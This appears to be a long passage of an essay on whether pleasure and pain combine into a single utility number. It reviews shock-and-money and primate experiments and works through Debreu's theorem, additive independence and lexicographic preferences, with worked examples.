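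Neuroscientists have run experiments on this question, many of them offering people money and electric shocks together. Talmi and Pine (2012), in *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, review this work and compare formulas that might describe how people choose. They define a benefit as anything about an outcome that raises its value at the moment of choice, and a cost as anything that lowers it, so these terms concern decision utility rather than experienced utility. Pain, effort and losing money count as costs. Risk and delay don't, because neither is bad on its own. For example, delay makes a reward less attractive, but many people would be glad to delay a punishment.

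### What subtraction does and doesn't rule out

In the additive model, the value of a mixed outcome is U(r) − U(c), where r is the amount of reward, c is the amount of cost, and U turns each amount into a value. The model allows value to rise more slowly as amounts grow, so that a second £10 adds less than the first. It also allows costs to count for more than rewards. If someone feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain, the formula becomes r − 2c. This is still a subtraction, so the finding that bad outweighs good is not evidence against the additive model.

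In the additive model, pain doesn't change how much the reward counts, so an extra pound adds the same value to an offer whether or not the offer includes a shock.

### Four formulas in which costs and benefits interact

Talmi and Pine describe four alternatives to the additive model. The table gives simplified versions, which assume that outcomes are certain and that amounts are already in units of value.

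| Model | Value of a mixed outcome | Value of a cost with no reward | What a cost does to the effect of extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | r − c | Negative | Nothing |
| Trade-off ratio | r ÷ c | Zero | Shrinks it |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r ÷ (1 + k·c) | Zero | Shrinks it |
| Right-shift of the utility curve | U(r − c) | Negative | Enlarges it |
| Bilinear | r − c − x·r·c | Negative | Shrinks it if x is positive, enlarges it if x is negative |

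The trade-off ratio divides what a person gains by what they give up. It described people's hypothetical choices between an expensive assembled desk and a cheaper one they would have to assemble well, but the researcher didn't compare it with subtraction. Another group compared the two methods in starlings that could walk to a small amount of food or fly to a larger one. Energy gained minus energy spent predicted the birds' choices better than the ratio of the two.

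Researchers borrowed hyperbolic discounting from studies of delay, where a reward loses value steeply over the first days and more slowly after that. In the formula, k sets how strongly a cost, such as effort, reduces the reward's value. In one experiment, people saw a blurred erotic picture and chose between making a little effort to see it clearly for a short time and making more effort to see it clearly for longer. The hyperbolic formula fitted their choices better than an exponential one. But every option included some reward, so the experiment couldn't show how well the formula describes choices that involve only costs.

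The right-shift model assumes that effort creates an expectation of payment. In Talmi and Pine's example, Thea has to mow the lawn and thinks $5 would be fair. Getting $5 only brings her back to zero, and getting nothing feels like a loss. Because the utility curve is steepest near zero, extra money matters more to her than it would without the chore. Suppose her utility is the square root of what she gets beyond her expectation. With no chore, going from $10 to $20 adds 1.31 units of utility. If she expects $5 for a chore, the same increase adds 1.64.

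The bilinear model, which came out of a review of animal research on dopamine, subtracts the cost from the reward and then subtracts or adds a term for the product of the two. In its full form, the reward, cost and product each have their own weight, and Talmi and Pine illustrate it with weights of 1, 1 and 0.06. A reward of 10 with a cost of 5 is then worth 10 − 5 − (0.06 × 10 × 5) = 2, whereas simple subtraction gives 5. If the reward rises to 20, the bilinear model gives 20 − 5 − 6 = 9 and simple subtraction gives 15. The increase adds only 7 in the bilinear model, rather than 10, because each unit of reward is worth 0.7 when the cost is 5. With these weights, extra reward would make an option worse once the cost passed about 16.7, so the formula can only hold over a limited range.

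### Telling the formulas apart

One test is to offer people options that have harms but no rewards. Patients sometimes face such choices, when no treatment can make them better than they are now. The ratio and the hyperbolic formula give every option without a reward a value of zero, which implies that a person doesn't care whether she gets 3 shocks or 12. *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* describes an experiment in which 35 people made such choices, between 3 and 12 real shocks at different delays. Anyone who prefers fewer shocks gives harm a negative value of its own.

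The hyperbolic formula never gives an offer a value below zero. If turning down an offer is worth zero, someone who followed the formula would accept one cent in return for the worst shock available. People refuse such offers, so the formula needs at least an extra rule about the lowest value worth accepting.

Another test is whether pain changes a person's sensitivity to reward. If we plot how often someone accepts an offer against the money in it, we get an S-shaped curve that rises from "almost never" to "almost always". Under the additive model, adding a shock to the offer moves the curve to the right, because the person now wants more money, but leaves it equally steep. If the shock also makes money count for less, the curve becomes flatter.

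A third possibility is to add the same cost to two options and see whether the preference between them changes. Talmi and Pine note that the hyperbolic formula predicts a shift towards the option with more reward and more pain. The bilinear formula can predict the opposite. Take option A, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and option B, with a reward of 16 and a cost of 3, and then add 5 to both costs:

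| Formula | A and B at first | A and B with 5 more cost | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 9 and 13 | 4 and 8 | B both times |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 5 and 4 | 1.43 and 1.78 | A, then B |
| Bilinear, x = 0.06 | 8.4 and 10.1 | 0.40 and 0.32 | B, then A |

The experiments below concentrate on the additive and bilinear models, so they leave much of this comparison undone.

### Money and electric shocks

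Talmi, Dayan and colleagues (2009), in *How Humans Integrate the Prospects of Pain and Reward during Choice*, gave people £20 each and had them choose repeatedly between two faces. One face carried a 75% chance of an outcome and the other a 25% chance of the same outcome. Each outcome combined a sum of money, from a loss of 57p to a gain of 57p, with either a barely perceptible touch on the hand or the strongest shock there that the person could tolerate without distress. Half the trials used the touch and half the shock. When the outcome was a gain and a touch, the 75% face was clearly better, but when it was a gain and a shock, people had to decide whether the money was worth the pain.

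The analysis covered 18 people, who each faced 384 of these choices. Talmi and colleagues scored each model on how badly it fitted the choices, plus a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower scores are better. A model with money alone scored 4,128. Subtracting a fixed amount for pain lowered the score to 3,851, and adding the bilinear interaction lowered it to 3,841. The interactive model had the best score, but 277 of the 287 points of improvement came from plain subtraction.

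Pain made 11 of the 18 participants less sensitive to money. The other seven wanted more money when a shock came with it but were just as sensitive to each extra penny, as the additive model predicts. People whose sensitivity fell more also tended to sweat more in response to the shocks, which suggests that the interaction appears when an unpleasant outcome feels threatening.

A flatter curve has other possible causes. How bad the shock seemed might have varied from trial to trial, but a model that assumed this fitted worse, with a score of 3,878. Pain might also have made people choose less consistently without changing how much they valued the money. With only one strength of shock, that would flatten the curve in exactly the same way. Brain scans give some support to the view that the money itself counted for less. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep structure that responds to reward,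 rose with the amount of money, but it rose less when the outcome included a shock than when it included a touch. However, the analysis couldn't isolate the pain signal needed to test the additive model.

People in this experiment reported more conflict when a gain came with a shock (an average of 4.1 on a nine-point scale) than when it came with a touch (1.6). pjeby is therefore right that conflict differs from indifference. But subtracting the pain from the gain still described most of their choices, so feeling torn is weak evidence that someone isn't subtracting the bad from the good.

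Park, Kahnt and colleagues (2011), in *Neurobiology of Value Integration*, used a wider range of pain. They had 24 men rate shocks of many strengths, then picked five for each man that were evenly spaced in unpleasantness. Each man accepted or refused 240 offers that paired one of his five shocks with between 1 and 99 cents. A random quarter of the decisions had real consequences. To compare the models, Park and colleagues fitted each one to three-quarters of a man's choices and checked how well it predicted the rest.

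The interactive model predicted choices better than the additive one when value was a straight-line function of money and pain. When the function could curve, the difference was no longer clear. But with both straight and curved functions, the interactive model better fitted activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, although this comparison used a fairly lenient statistical threshold.

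The result for choices reflects a general difficulty in telling subtraction apart from other rules. Ranking options by r ÷ c gives the same order as ranking them by log r − log c, so the trade-off ratio is subtraction on a logarithmic scale. The right-shift model is even closer to subtraction, since U(r − c) always ranks options in the same order as r − c when outcomes are certain. Whether people subtract therefore depends partly on how we measure the reward and the cost beforehand. An experiment can count against subtraction only if it fixes those measures independently or uses more than the order of preference, such as how often people accept each offer.

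### Monkeys offered food with a puff of air

In *Localized Microstimulation of Primate Pregenual Cingulate Cortex Induces Negative Decision-Making*, Amemori and Graybiel (2012) trained macaques to read two bars on a screen. The length of the red bar showed how much food was on offer, and the length of the yellow bar showed the strength of the air puff that would come with it. A monkey could accept both, or decline both and get a small standard amount of food instead.

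When Amemori and Graybiel plotted these decisions, a straight line separated the offers the monkeys accepted from those they declined. Each extra unit of air puff therefore took the same amount of extra food to offset, however much food was already on offer. Talmi and Pine report that the additive model fitted the choices better than both the bilinear model and more complicated formulas.

Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show two groups that look more like opposite readings of one scale than like pjeby's separate systems for pleasure and pain. Both groups were in the region above and in front of the one that Park and colleagues identified. One group fired more when things looked good for the monkey, and the other when they looked bad. Many neurons in both groups tracked the overall value of the expected outcome, in opposite directions, even in a second task where both bars stood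 for food and nothing unpleasant could happen. Some therefore fired more for a small meal than for a large one, which a detector of threats wouldn't do. Some other neurons, however, tracked only the strength of the air puff.

Amemori and Graybiel also passed a weak current through 97 sites in and around this region. The current changed the monkeys' choices at 15 sites, and at 13 of those it made them decline more offers. All 13 were in one small zone where the "bad" neurons outnumbered the "good" ones. The current had no such effect when both bars stood for food, and the anti-anxiety drug diazepam blocked its effect in the task with air puffs.

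The current tilted the line between acceptance and refusal, so the monkeys now needed more food to accept each added unit of air puff. Talmi and Pine suggest that the air puff had become more threatening, which made the monkeys less sensitive to food, as shocks did for some people. Amemori and Graybiel think it more likely that the monkeys overestimated how unpleasant the air puff would be. The tilt alone is consistent with both explanations, because the line's slope depends only on the ratio between the weights given to food and air puff.

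Later work also gives reward and punishment separate weights that can change. Amemori, Graybiel and Amemori (2024), in *Cingulate microstimulation induces negative decision-making via reduced top-down influence*, stimulated the subgenual region itself in two monkeys. Refusals rose noticeably in 10 of 38 sessions, and acceptances rose noticeably in three. In those 10 sessions, the weight on the air puff grew relative to the weight on the reward, and this change continued after the stimulation ended.

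A study of people points the same way. *Enhanced behavioural and neural sensitivity to punishments in chronic pain and fatigue* compares 29 patients with chronic inflammatory arthritis and 28 healthy people. Participants chose repeatedly among four boxes, each of which could give a gain of £1, a loss of £1, both or neither, according to PsyPost's *Chronic pain rewires how the brain processes punishment, new research suggests*. The patients were more sensitive to punishment. In results like these, good and bad are separate in that the weight on one can change without the weight on the other, but a weighted subtraction can still describe each choice.

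### What happens when the outcome arrives

Several experiments measure how people respond to good and bad outcomes after a choice, rather than how they choose. Jaiswal, Chakravarthula and Padmala (2024), in *Additive Effects of Monetary Loss and Positive Emotion in the Human Brain*, scanned 35 men as they chose between pictures of chairs and planes, trying to avoid losing two rupees each time. After each choice, another picture showed the result. In one half of the experiment, an erotic or romantic picture meant a loss and a neutral one meant no loss. In the other half, this was reversed. The researchers could therefore compare the same loss when it came with a pleasant picture and when it came with a neutral one.

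Both the pictures and the losses affected activity in the striatum, the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Jaiswal and colleagues found no evidence that either changed the effect of the other, which fits the additive model. But the computer had fixed the results in advance, whatever the men chose, so the experiment can't show how people weigh a mixed offer. *The effect of concurrent reward on aversive information processing in the brain* likewise reports no sign that money dampened the brain's response to a shock, or vice versa.

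Pain can even strengthen the response to reward. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Pain modulates neural responses to reward in the medial prefrontal cortex*, put a cream containing capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, on the forearms of 25 people and ordinary hand cream on those of 25 others. Everyone then played a guessing game for money, rigged so that each player won half the time. A region of the medial prefrontal cortex, chosen for its response to winning, responded more strongly in the people in pain. They also thought they had guessed right 56.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the others. The pain here was a background condition, not something people had to accept in order to win, which may be why the effect was the opposite of the one Talmi and colleagues found.

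Choosing to accept a pain can also change how much it hurts. *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* describes an experiment in which people accepted an electric stimulus for a small reward in 22% of trials and for a large one in 78%. Those who accepted the small reward then felt the stimulus as less intense than people did in a comparison condition. If agreeing to a pain makes it hurt less, a single measurement of its badness can't be used for every offer. This is a bigger problem for a formula that predicts experienced utility than for one that predicts decision utility, which depends on how bad the person expects the pain to be.

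### The search for a common scale in the brain

If a single quantity guides choice, the brain might compute it somewhere. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) argues that a few brain areas encode the values of different rewards on a common scale, and that the main one is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Where our brain computes value* (Bownds, 2009) summarises an experiment in which people in a scanner made real decisions about buying food, other goods and monetary gambles. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed how much each person valued the item, whichever kind it was.

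Bartra, McGuire and Kable reached a similar view in 2013 after pooling 206 imaging studies. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum mostly rose with value, for both money and things like food. In several other areas, including the insula, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others. One explanation is that these areas respond to how much an outcome matters, whether it is good or bad.

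Other evidence comes from comparing two drawbacks, delay and risk. In a study that Talmi and Pine review, people chose between small immediate rewards and larger delayed ones, and separately between small certain rewards and larger risky ones. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each person valued each delayed or risky reward. When people later chose between a delayed reward and a risky one with the same calculated value, they were indifferent, as a common scale would predict. Activity in the striatum and in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, varied with value in both kinds of choice.

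The brain may use some of the same regions to evaluate pain and reward. Bownds (2022) describes a study in which 57 people accepted or refused combinations of pain and money. The pattern of brain activity that predicted how much pain an offer involved included activity in the striatum, which also encodes reward. We would expect this overlap if the brain puts pain and money on one scale, but the overlap doesn't prove that it does, since one region can carry two separate signals.

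The evidence for effort is less consistent. In the experiment with blurred pictures, rewards that people had to wait for produced the usual pattern in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but rewards that took effort did not. For those, activity in the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex rose as the reward's value fell. Another group found the opposite in the same part of the cingulate cortex, where activity rose with the value of effortful rewards. If the brain used a common scale, activity should track value in the same regions and in the same direction whether people wait or work for a reward.

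Recordings from single neurons also conflict. A neuron that encodes overall value should respond to both the size of a reward and how soon it will arrive. One group found that the neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex that responded to delay didn't also respond to size. Experiments on monkeys, and on a similar area in pigeons, found neurons that seemed to combine the two. *When knowledge hurts*, a paper on people's willingness to suffer pain for information, mentions another group's argument that orbitofrontal neurons encode several variables in a way that is incompatible with combining those variables into one.

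Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain computes value by default. Brain activity that rises with value in an experiment might instead reflect attention or readiness to act, since people attend more to what they want. Many everyday choices may also follow rules that need no overall value. A shopper who always buys the cheapest brand she recognises compares the prices of familiar brands without working out what each packet is worth to her.

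Evidence for or against a common scale in the brain would not settle the dispute over utility functions. The values on a common scale could come from subtracting pain from pleasure, or from a formula in which the two interact. The shopper's rule ranks every packet on the shelf, so a utility function can describe her choices even if nothing in her brain resembles one. The lack of a common scale would be evidence against utility functions as an account of how people decide, but not against using them to predict what people will choose.

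### Failing to subtract and lacking a single value

The wiki's statement is too strong. Adding reward and loss predicted the monkeys' choices better than the alternatives did, and it accounted for most of the effect of pain in Talmi and colleagues' experiment. But a formula with one more term does better for people like the 11 whose sensitivity to money fell under threat of a shock.

But that formula still gives each option one number. Park and colleagues illustrate interaction with diners, many of whom prefer red wine with cheese and white wine with fish. Adding a fixed score for the wine to a fixed score for the food can't capture these preferences. But a diner can still rank all four combinations of food and wine from best to worst, and that ranking is enough for a utility function because it scores whole outcomes.

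In Ben's case, interaction even helps the argument for a single number. Under simple subtraction, the party, with 8 for good and 8 for bad, tied with tidying the drawer. With the weights from the earlier example, the bilinear formula gives the party 8 − 8 − (0.06 × 8 × 8), or −3.84, and the drawer still gets 0, so the formula predicts that Ben will stay at home. The party's score still doesn't describe his state of mind, since a mildly unpleasant evening with nothing good about it could also score −3.84.

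The wiki's claim about exploitation doesn't follow from a failure of subtraction either. Someone whose choices fit the bilinear formula ranks all her options consistently. If she only trades for options that the formula scores higher, no series of trades can return her to where she started with less money. Exploitation requires a ranking that is circular or that changes during the trades.

pjeby's more radical suggestion, that negative evaluation removes an option instead of lowering its score, would be a bigger departure from these formulas. The shock experiments give it little support. A veto should hold however much money is on offer, but in Talmi and colleagues' experiment the shock affected choices only when the gains were in the lower half of the range. With larger gains, people chose as if the shock weren't there. These were mild pains and small sums, however, because ethical rules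 limit what experimenters can do to volunteers. The results say little about whether people would trade away something they regard as forbidden, such as betraying a friend.

A more important limitation for the idea of a single number is that every model in the experiments assigns one value to each option and treats any departure from it as random error. If a person had no settled ranking of some offers, the models would treat her choices as noise around one, and the best-fitting formula would still produce a number for each offer. To test whether a single value exists, an experimenter has to look for patterns that no fixed ranking can produce. One is a preference that reverses when a third option appears, as Amartya's did with the cake. Another is refusing to swap two things in either direction, even after one of them gets better, as taw reported.

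## When two scales can be merged into one number

The models in the shock experiments all combined reward and pain into one value for each option. This can be done for a real person only if her ranking of outcomes that mix good and bad meets certain conditions, which economists have worked out. We can state their results most simply by describing each outcome as a pair (g, b), where g is the amount of good and b is the amount of bad.

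*A Simple Two-Axis Model of Subjective States*, a 2018 LessWrong post by moridinamael, gives the example of an old friend who is in town briefly while you have a headache. You are happy to see the friend, and the headache doesn't cancel the happiness. Talking might make the headache worse than it would be if you stayed in bed, or the conversation might be so good that you notice the pain less. moridinamael therefore drew joy and suffering as two axes, and rejected the idea that one unit of suffering equals minus one unit of joy. moridinamael accepted that someone could collapse the two axes into one, but questioned why they would want to.

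Suppose Clara is in this position, and that she rates four possible afternoons from 0 to 10 for good and for bad (the numbers are invented):

| Afternoon | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, no headache | 7 | 0 |
| Friend and headache | 7 | 6 |
| No friend, no headache | 2 | 0 |
| No friend, headache | 1 | 5 |

The ratings alone don't determine whether an afternoon with both the friend and the headache is better than an afternoon with neither, because the first has more good and the second has less bad.

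### Indifference curves and Debreu's theorem

We can plot every possible afternoon on a graph, with good along the bottom and bad up the side. An indifference curve joins all the afternoons that Clara finds equally desirable. The curves slope upwards, since an afternoon with more bad needs more good to make up for it. They never cross, because if two curves shared an afternoon, transitivity would make every afternoon on both equally desirable, and they would be a single curve. A utility function gives each curve a number, much as a contour map gives each contour a height.

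In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that a continuous utility function exists for any ranking of such pairs that is complete, transitive and continuous. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a continuous ranking as one without sudden jumps, so if Clara prefers one afternoon to another, she still prefers it after any small enough changes to either or both.

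The general proof is difficult, but there is a simple construction for people who always prefer more good and less bad. The afternoon with the friend and the headache, (7, 6), is worse than (7, 0), which has the same good and no bad, and better than (0, 6), which has the same bad and no good. We can move gradually from (0, 6) to (7, 0) by first reducing the bad to zero and then increasing the good. This path starts at something worse than the real afternoon and ends at something better, so because Clara's ranking has no jumps, some point along it must be exactly as desirable as the afternoon.

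Suppose the afternoon with the friend and the headache matches (3, 0). We then give it the number 3. If the afternoon in bed matches (0, 4), we give it −4. The quiet afternoon, with neither friend nor headache, is already on the path at (2, 0), so it gets 2. Clara therefore prefers to see her friend. Subtracting her ratings would have given 7 − 6 = 1 for the visit and 2 for the quiet afternoon, wrongly predicting that she would prefer the quiet afternoon. One number per afternoon is enough to represent her ranking, but we can't find those numbers by subtracting one rating from the other.

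As with Ben's party, the number doesn't show how the afternoon felt. moridinamael makes a similar point about whole lives. A life might seem not worth living because suffering is always high or because joy is always low, and its position on a single scale doesn't show which.

### Is utility for choosing, or a fact about people?

In a comment on the post, the user zulupineapple replied that nobody had proposed putting everything that happens in a brain into one number: "Utility is for choosing the best outcome. Your 2d model can't do that." That is true of the two axes by themselves, which rank one afternoon above another only when it is better on one axis and no worse on the other.

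Another commenter objected that the purpose of a utility function is irrelevant to whether a person has one. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function exists only if the person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and whether they do is an empirical question. If they don't, the person has no such function, however useful one would be. The commenter compared zulupineapple's question to asking what benefit we get from using three dimensions to measure space.

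The commenter also argued that people can make decisions without a full ranking. Someone might prefer B, C and D to A, but also prefer B to C, C to D and D to B. She has no utility function over the four options, but she can still tell that leaving A is an improvement.

Both sides have a point, but neither gave evidence of how consistent people's preferences are. Osborne and Rubinstein report results from an online questionnaire that asks people to compare nine holiday packages two at a time. Of about 1,300 sets of answers collected by April 2018, only 15% were fully transitive. The median respondent broke transitivity in 6 of the 84 possible groups of three packages. The questionnaire is long and was designed to show how easily inconsistencies arise, so these figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are in important decisions. They suggest that an exact utility function is rare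 but that an approximate one could often fit well.

moridinamael's own standard also comes close to requiring a utility function. In the comments, moridinamael wrote that an AI that fully understood human experience could reliably say whether someone would prefer the friend with the headache or neither. If it could do this for every pair of outcomes, and the answers were consistent, they would form a complete ranking. The two axes would then be a way of working out the ranking rather than an alternative to it.

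### Why subtraction needs more than a ranking

People often make decisions by scoring pros and cons and adding up the scores. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a choice between two flats to show how this can go wrong. Flat A is central (+2) but small (−1) and expensive (−3), for a total of −2. Flat B is far out (−2), large (+3) and a little expensive (−1), for a total of 0. If we add "short commute" and "can get up later" to the list, each worth +1 for A and −1 for B, A rises to 0 and B falls to −2. The winner changes although the flats are the same, because location is now counted three times.

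To add scores, we need aspects that contribute separately to the value of the whole. Whether they do so doesn't depend on whether they are correlated. Central flats usually cost more, but a person can still care about location and cost separately. Similarly, evidence that good and bad feelings tend to move in opposite directions doesn't show whether their scores can be added.

For a pair of good and bad, the additive form is u(g, b) = v(g) − w(b), where v and w can be any functions that rise as g and b rise, so Clara's original ratings don't have to be the right scales. If we relabel the axes of her graph with v(g) and w(b), her indifference curves become parallel straight lines. So her ranking is additive if we can stretch or squeeze each axis separately until all the curves are straight and parallel. Debreu studied this problem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960),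 using G. Thomsen's geometric result about families of parallel lines.

One requirement is independence: if Clara prefers more good at one level of bad, she must prefer it at every level, and likewise for less bad. Anyone who always wants more good and less bad passes this test, but it isn't enough. An exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein shows why. A woman choosing a flat prefers 5 rooms on floor 12 to 4 rooms on floor 20. She prefers 4 rooms on floor 5 to 2 rooms on floor 12, and 2 rooms on floor 20 to 5 rooms on floor 5. We can fit these preferences into a complete ranking in which more rooms and higher floors are always better, with 9 for the best flat:

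| | Floor 5 | Floor 12 | Floor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rooms | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 rooms | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 rooms | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The table is a utility function, but no sum of a score R for rooms and a score F for the floor gives the same ranking. Her three preferences would require:

- R(5) + F(12) > R(4) + F(20)
- R(4) + F(5) > R(2) + F(12)
- R(2) + F(20) > R(5) + F(5)

If we add the three lines together, each side contains R(2), R(4), R(5), F(5), F(12) and F(20) exactly once. The two totals are therefore equal, but the left one would have to be greater, which is impossible. The same argument works if we replace rooms with the length of a visit and floors with freedom from headache.

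The missing requirement is a cancellation condition. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, derive a version of it that uses only indifference. Suppose Clara is indifferent between:

- a one-hour visit with a mild headache and a two-hour visit with a severe one;
- a two-hour visit with no headache and a three-hour visit with a mild one.

The second hour makes up for the headache going from mild to severe, and the third hour makes up for it going from nothing to mild. If the values add, the two extra hours together make up for the headache going from nothing to severe, so Clara must be indifferent between one hour with no headache and three hours with a severe one. If she isn't, perhaps because a third hour is no fun with a severe headache, no subtraction can represent her ranking, whatever scales we use for visits and headaches.

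Independence and cancellation guarantee an additive function if a few technical conditions also hold. There must be enough exact matches between outcomes, and a series of equal improvements must eventually pass any fixed outcome. Lists with three or more aspects don't need a separate cancellation condition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that it is enough for the ranking of two lists that agree on some aspects to depend only on the others. A model with just one good scale and one bad scale has only two aspects, so it does need the cancellation condition.

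### What rankings can't show but gambles can

We can test for subtraction without first measuring pleasure and pain by looking for a pattern that violates cancellation. Finding one would rule out subtraction. But some formulas that look very different from subtraction also satisfy cancellation, including the trade-off ratio, which is subtraction on a logarithmic scale.

The bilinear formula from the pain experiments is another example. With an interaction of 0.06, the value of a reward r and a cost c was r − c − 0.06·r·c. This equals (r + 16.7) × (1 − 0.06·c) − 16.7, after rounding. As long as c is below about 16.7, both brackets are positive, so we can take logarithms and turn the product into a sum. The bilinear formula therefore ranks sure outcomes exactly as we would by putting rewards and costs on different scales and then subtracting, so we can't tell from someone's rankings alone which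 of the two they are doing.

Gambles can. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described a condition called additive independence, which concerns gambles that recombine the same parts. Let Clara choose between two coin tosses:

- Toss 1: heads, she sees her friend and has a headache; tails, neither.
- Toss 2: heads, she sees her friend and has no headache; tails, she has a headache and doesn't see her friend.

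Both gambles give her a 50% chance of seeing her friend and a 50% chance of a headache. They differ only in whether the two occur together. Lecture slides also titled *Multiattribute Utility Theory* use indifference between gambles like these as the test of additive independence. *2534 Lecture 2*, from a University of Toronto course, gives the general rule that an expected-utility function is additive if and only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each aspect the same probabilities.

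To see why, write F for seeing the friend, H for the headache and 0 for neither. Indifference between the tosses means u(F and H) + u(0) = u(F) + u(H). Subtracting u(H) and u(0) from both sides gives u(F and H) − u(H) = u(F) − u(0), so seeing the friend adds the same utility whether or not Clara has a headache.

If the visit is worth 10 and the headache costs 5, subtraction gives both tosses an expected utility of 2.5. The bilinear formula also gives 2.5 for toss 2, but gives 1 for toss 1, because the headache spoils part of the visit. Someone else might prefer toss 1 because they would then have company if the headache comes. Both people can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so one number per outcome is enough for each of them.

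A weaker condition, utility independence, leads to formulas of the bilinear kind. It requires that Clara's preferences among gambles on the visit don't depend on her headache, and that her preferences among gambles on the headache don't depend on the visit. If p is the value of the visit and q the value of being free from pain, each on a scale from 0 to 1, her utility function has the form k₁p + k₂q + (1 − k₁ − k₂)pq. When k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term disappears, leaving a weighted sum. So an interaction between good and bad can follow from a consistent way of treating risk, and needn't be an arbitrary correction to subtraction.

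### When one number is impossible

Some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function at all. Suppose Clara gives avoiding bad lexical priority, so that an afternoon with less bad always wins and good counts only when the bad is exactly equal. Let both scales run continuously from 0 to 1. Osborne and Rubinstein, who credit the result to Debreu, prove that no assignment of real numbers can represent this ranking. In terms of good and bad, the proof goes as follows:

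1. Suppose a utility function u did represent the ranking. For every level of bad b, Clara prefers the most good to the least, so u(1, b) is greater than u(0, b). The numbers between them form an interval.
2. Intervals for different levels of bad can't overlap. Clara prefers the least good at a lower level of bad to the most good at a higher level, so the whole interval for the lower level lies above the other one.
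3. Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction, such as 3/4 or 17/50. We can therefore pick a fraction from each interval, and no two levels of bad get the same one.
4. It is possible to arrange all fractions in a numbered list. But the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every real number between 0 and 1. There are too many levels of bad for each to have its own fraction, so u can't exist.

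Clara's ranking is a counterexample to zulupineapple's claim that anyone whose answers are consistent can put all outcomes "on a single line, from best to worst". Her outcomes do have an order from best to worst, but no way of assigning one real number to each outcome preserves that order. We can represent her ranking with a pair of numbers for each outcome if we always compare the numbers for bad first.

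Debreu's theorem doesn't apply here because the ranking has a jump. If her headache is 0.3 either way, Clara prefers a wonderful conversation to none. But she prefers a headache of 0.3 with no conversation to a headache of 0.300001 with a wonderful conversation.

One number can represent the ranking if bad comes in whole steps. Suppose Clara rates headaches (b) as 0, 1, 2 and so on, and conversations (g) anywhere from 0 to 10. The function g/11 − b then represents her ranking, because even the best conversation adds only 10/11, while each step of headache subtracts 1. A headache of 2 with no conversation scores −2, and a headache of 3 with the best conversation scores about −2.09. If good has no upper limit, the formula arctan(g)/π, which Zheng uses in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, squeezes it into a range of length 1. Zheng also shows that, for infinite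 scales, a utility function exists exactly when the levels of every scale but the last can be put in a numbered list.

Osborne and Rubinstein give the everyday example of a cinema with 2,000 seats in 40 rows of 50. A woman wants to sit as far back as possible, and within a row as far left as possible. If r is the row counted from the front and c is the column counted from the left, 50r − c + 1 numbers the seats from 1, her least preferred, to 2,000, her most preferred.

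Nobody can distinguish infinitely many strengths of headache, so in practice a lexical ranking of sure outcomes nearly always has a utility function. But the function depends on how finely we measure. If Clara rates her headaches in half-steps instead, we have to halve the weight on good. As the steps get finer, that weight approaches zero.

A priority that stops at a threshold is easier to represent. Suppose Clara cares only about her headache while it is 3 or more, and only about the conversation once it is below 3. We can score an afternoon as −b in the first case and g in the second. The score jumps at 3, but each afternoon still has one number, so a utility function doesn't have to be continuous. We can represent the veto that pjeby suggested in the same way, by giving every forbidden option a lower number than every permitted one.

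### Strict priority and small risks

Gambles make strict priority harder to represent, even when bad comes in whole steps. With the function g/11 − b, one extra point of conversation is worth 1/11 of a step of headache, so Clara would accept up to about a 9% chance of a headache one step worse to get that point. If she puts avoiding bad first, for risks as well as certain outcomes, she should refuse any such chance. Her preferences then break the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, and no expected-utility function fits them.

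The commenter who had called the axioms an empirical matter thought that people violate continuity more often than transitivity, and that these violations are harder to show to be irrational. One example was a preference for losing any number of chickens over accepting any probability, however small, of a grandmother's death. An opponent replied that chickens are wealth that belongs to real people, and asked whether the commenter would also give up any amount of money. The commenter said no, but would give up quite large sums to avoid fairly small risks. That is an ordinary trade-off, which a single function can represent. The example is much weaker as a result, because the strict priority seems to hold only when the commenter isn't paying.

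One participant later suggested a milder way to break the continuity axiom, in which a person maximises expected utility and uses a further preference only to settle exact ties. The utility function still predicts every choice except the ties, so it is almost as useful as before. The same reasoning counts against strict priority for avoiding bad as a description of people. If bad varies continuously, exact ties almost never happen, so good would hardly ever affect what someone does. People who go out to see friends despite a small risk of an accident don't choose that way, whatever the moral case for putting suffering first.

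### The missing zero

Clara's visit scored 3 and her afternoon in bed scored −4, but the zero between them came from the ratings we started with, not from the function. Those ratings already had a point with no good and no bad. As with Ana's holidays, we could add 10 to every score without changing any choice, and then neither afternoon would be negative. According to the Toronto lecture, analysts commonly fit utilities between 0 and 1, which leaves no negative numbers.

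To call an outcome positive or negative, we therefore need information that a von Neumann–Morgenstern function doesn't contain. There are several places to put the zero, and they can give different answers. Suppose Clara is in bed with a headache of 5 and takes a tablet that reduces it to 3:

| Zero point | How the afternoon after the tablet counts |
|---|---|
| Her present state | Positive, because her headache has improved |
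| What she expected | Negative, if she expected the tablet to cure it |
| A neutral feeling | Negative, if she still feels more bad than good |
| Dreamless sleep | Positive, if she would rather be awake |
| The worst possible outcome | Positive, like almost everything else |

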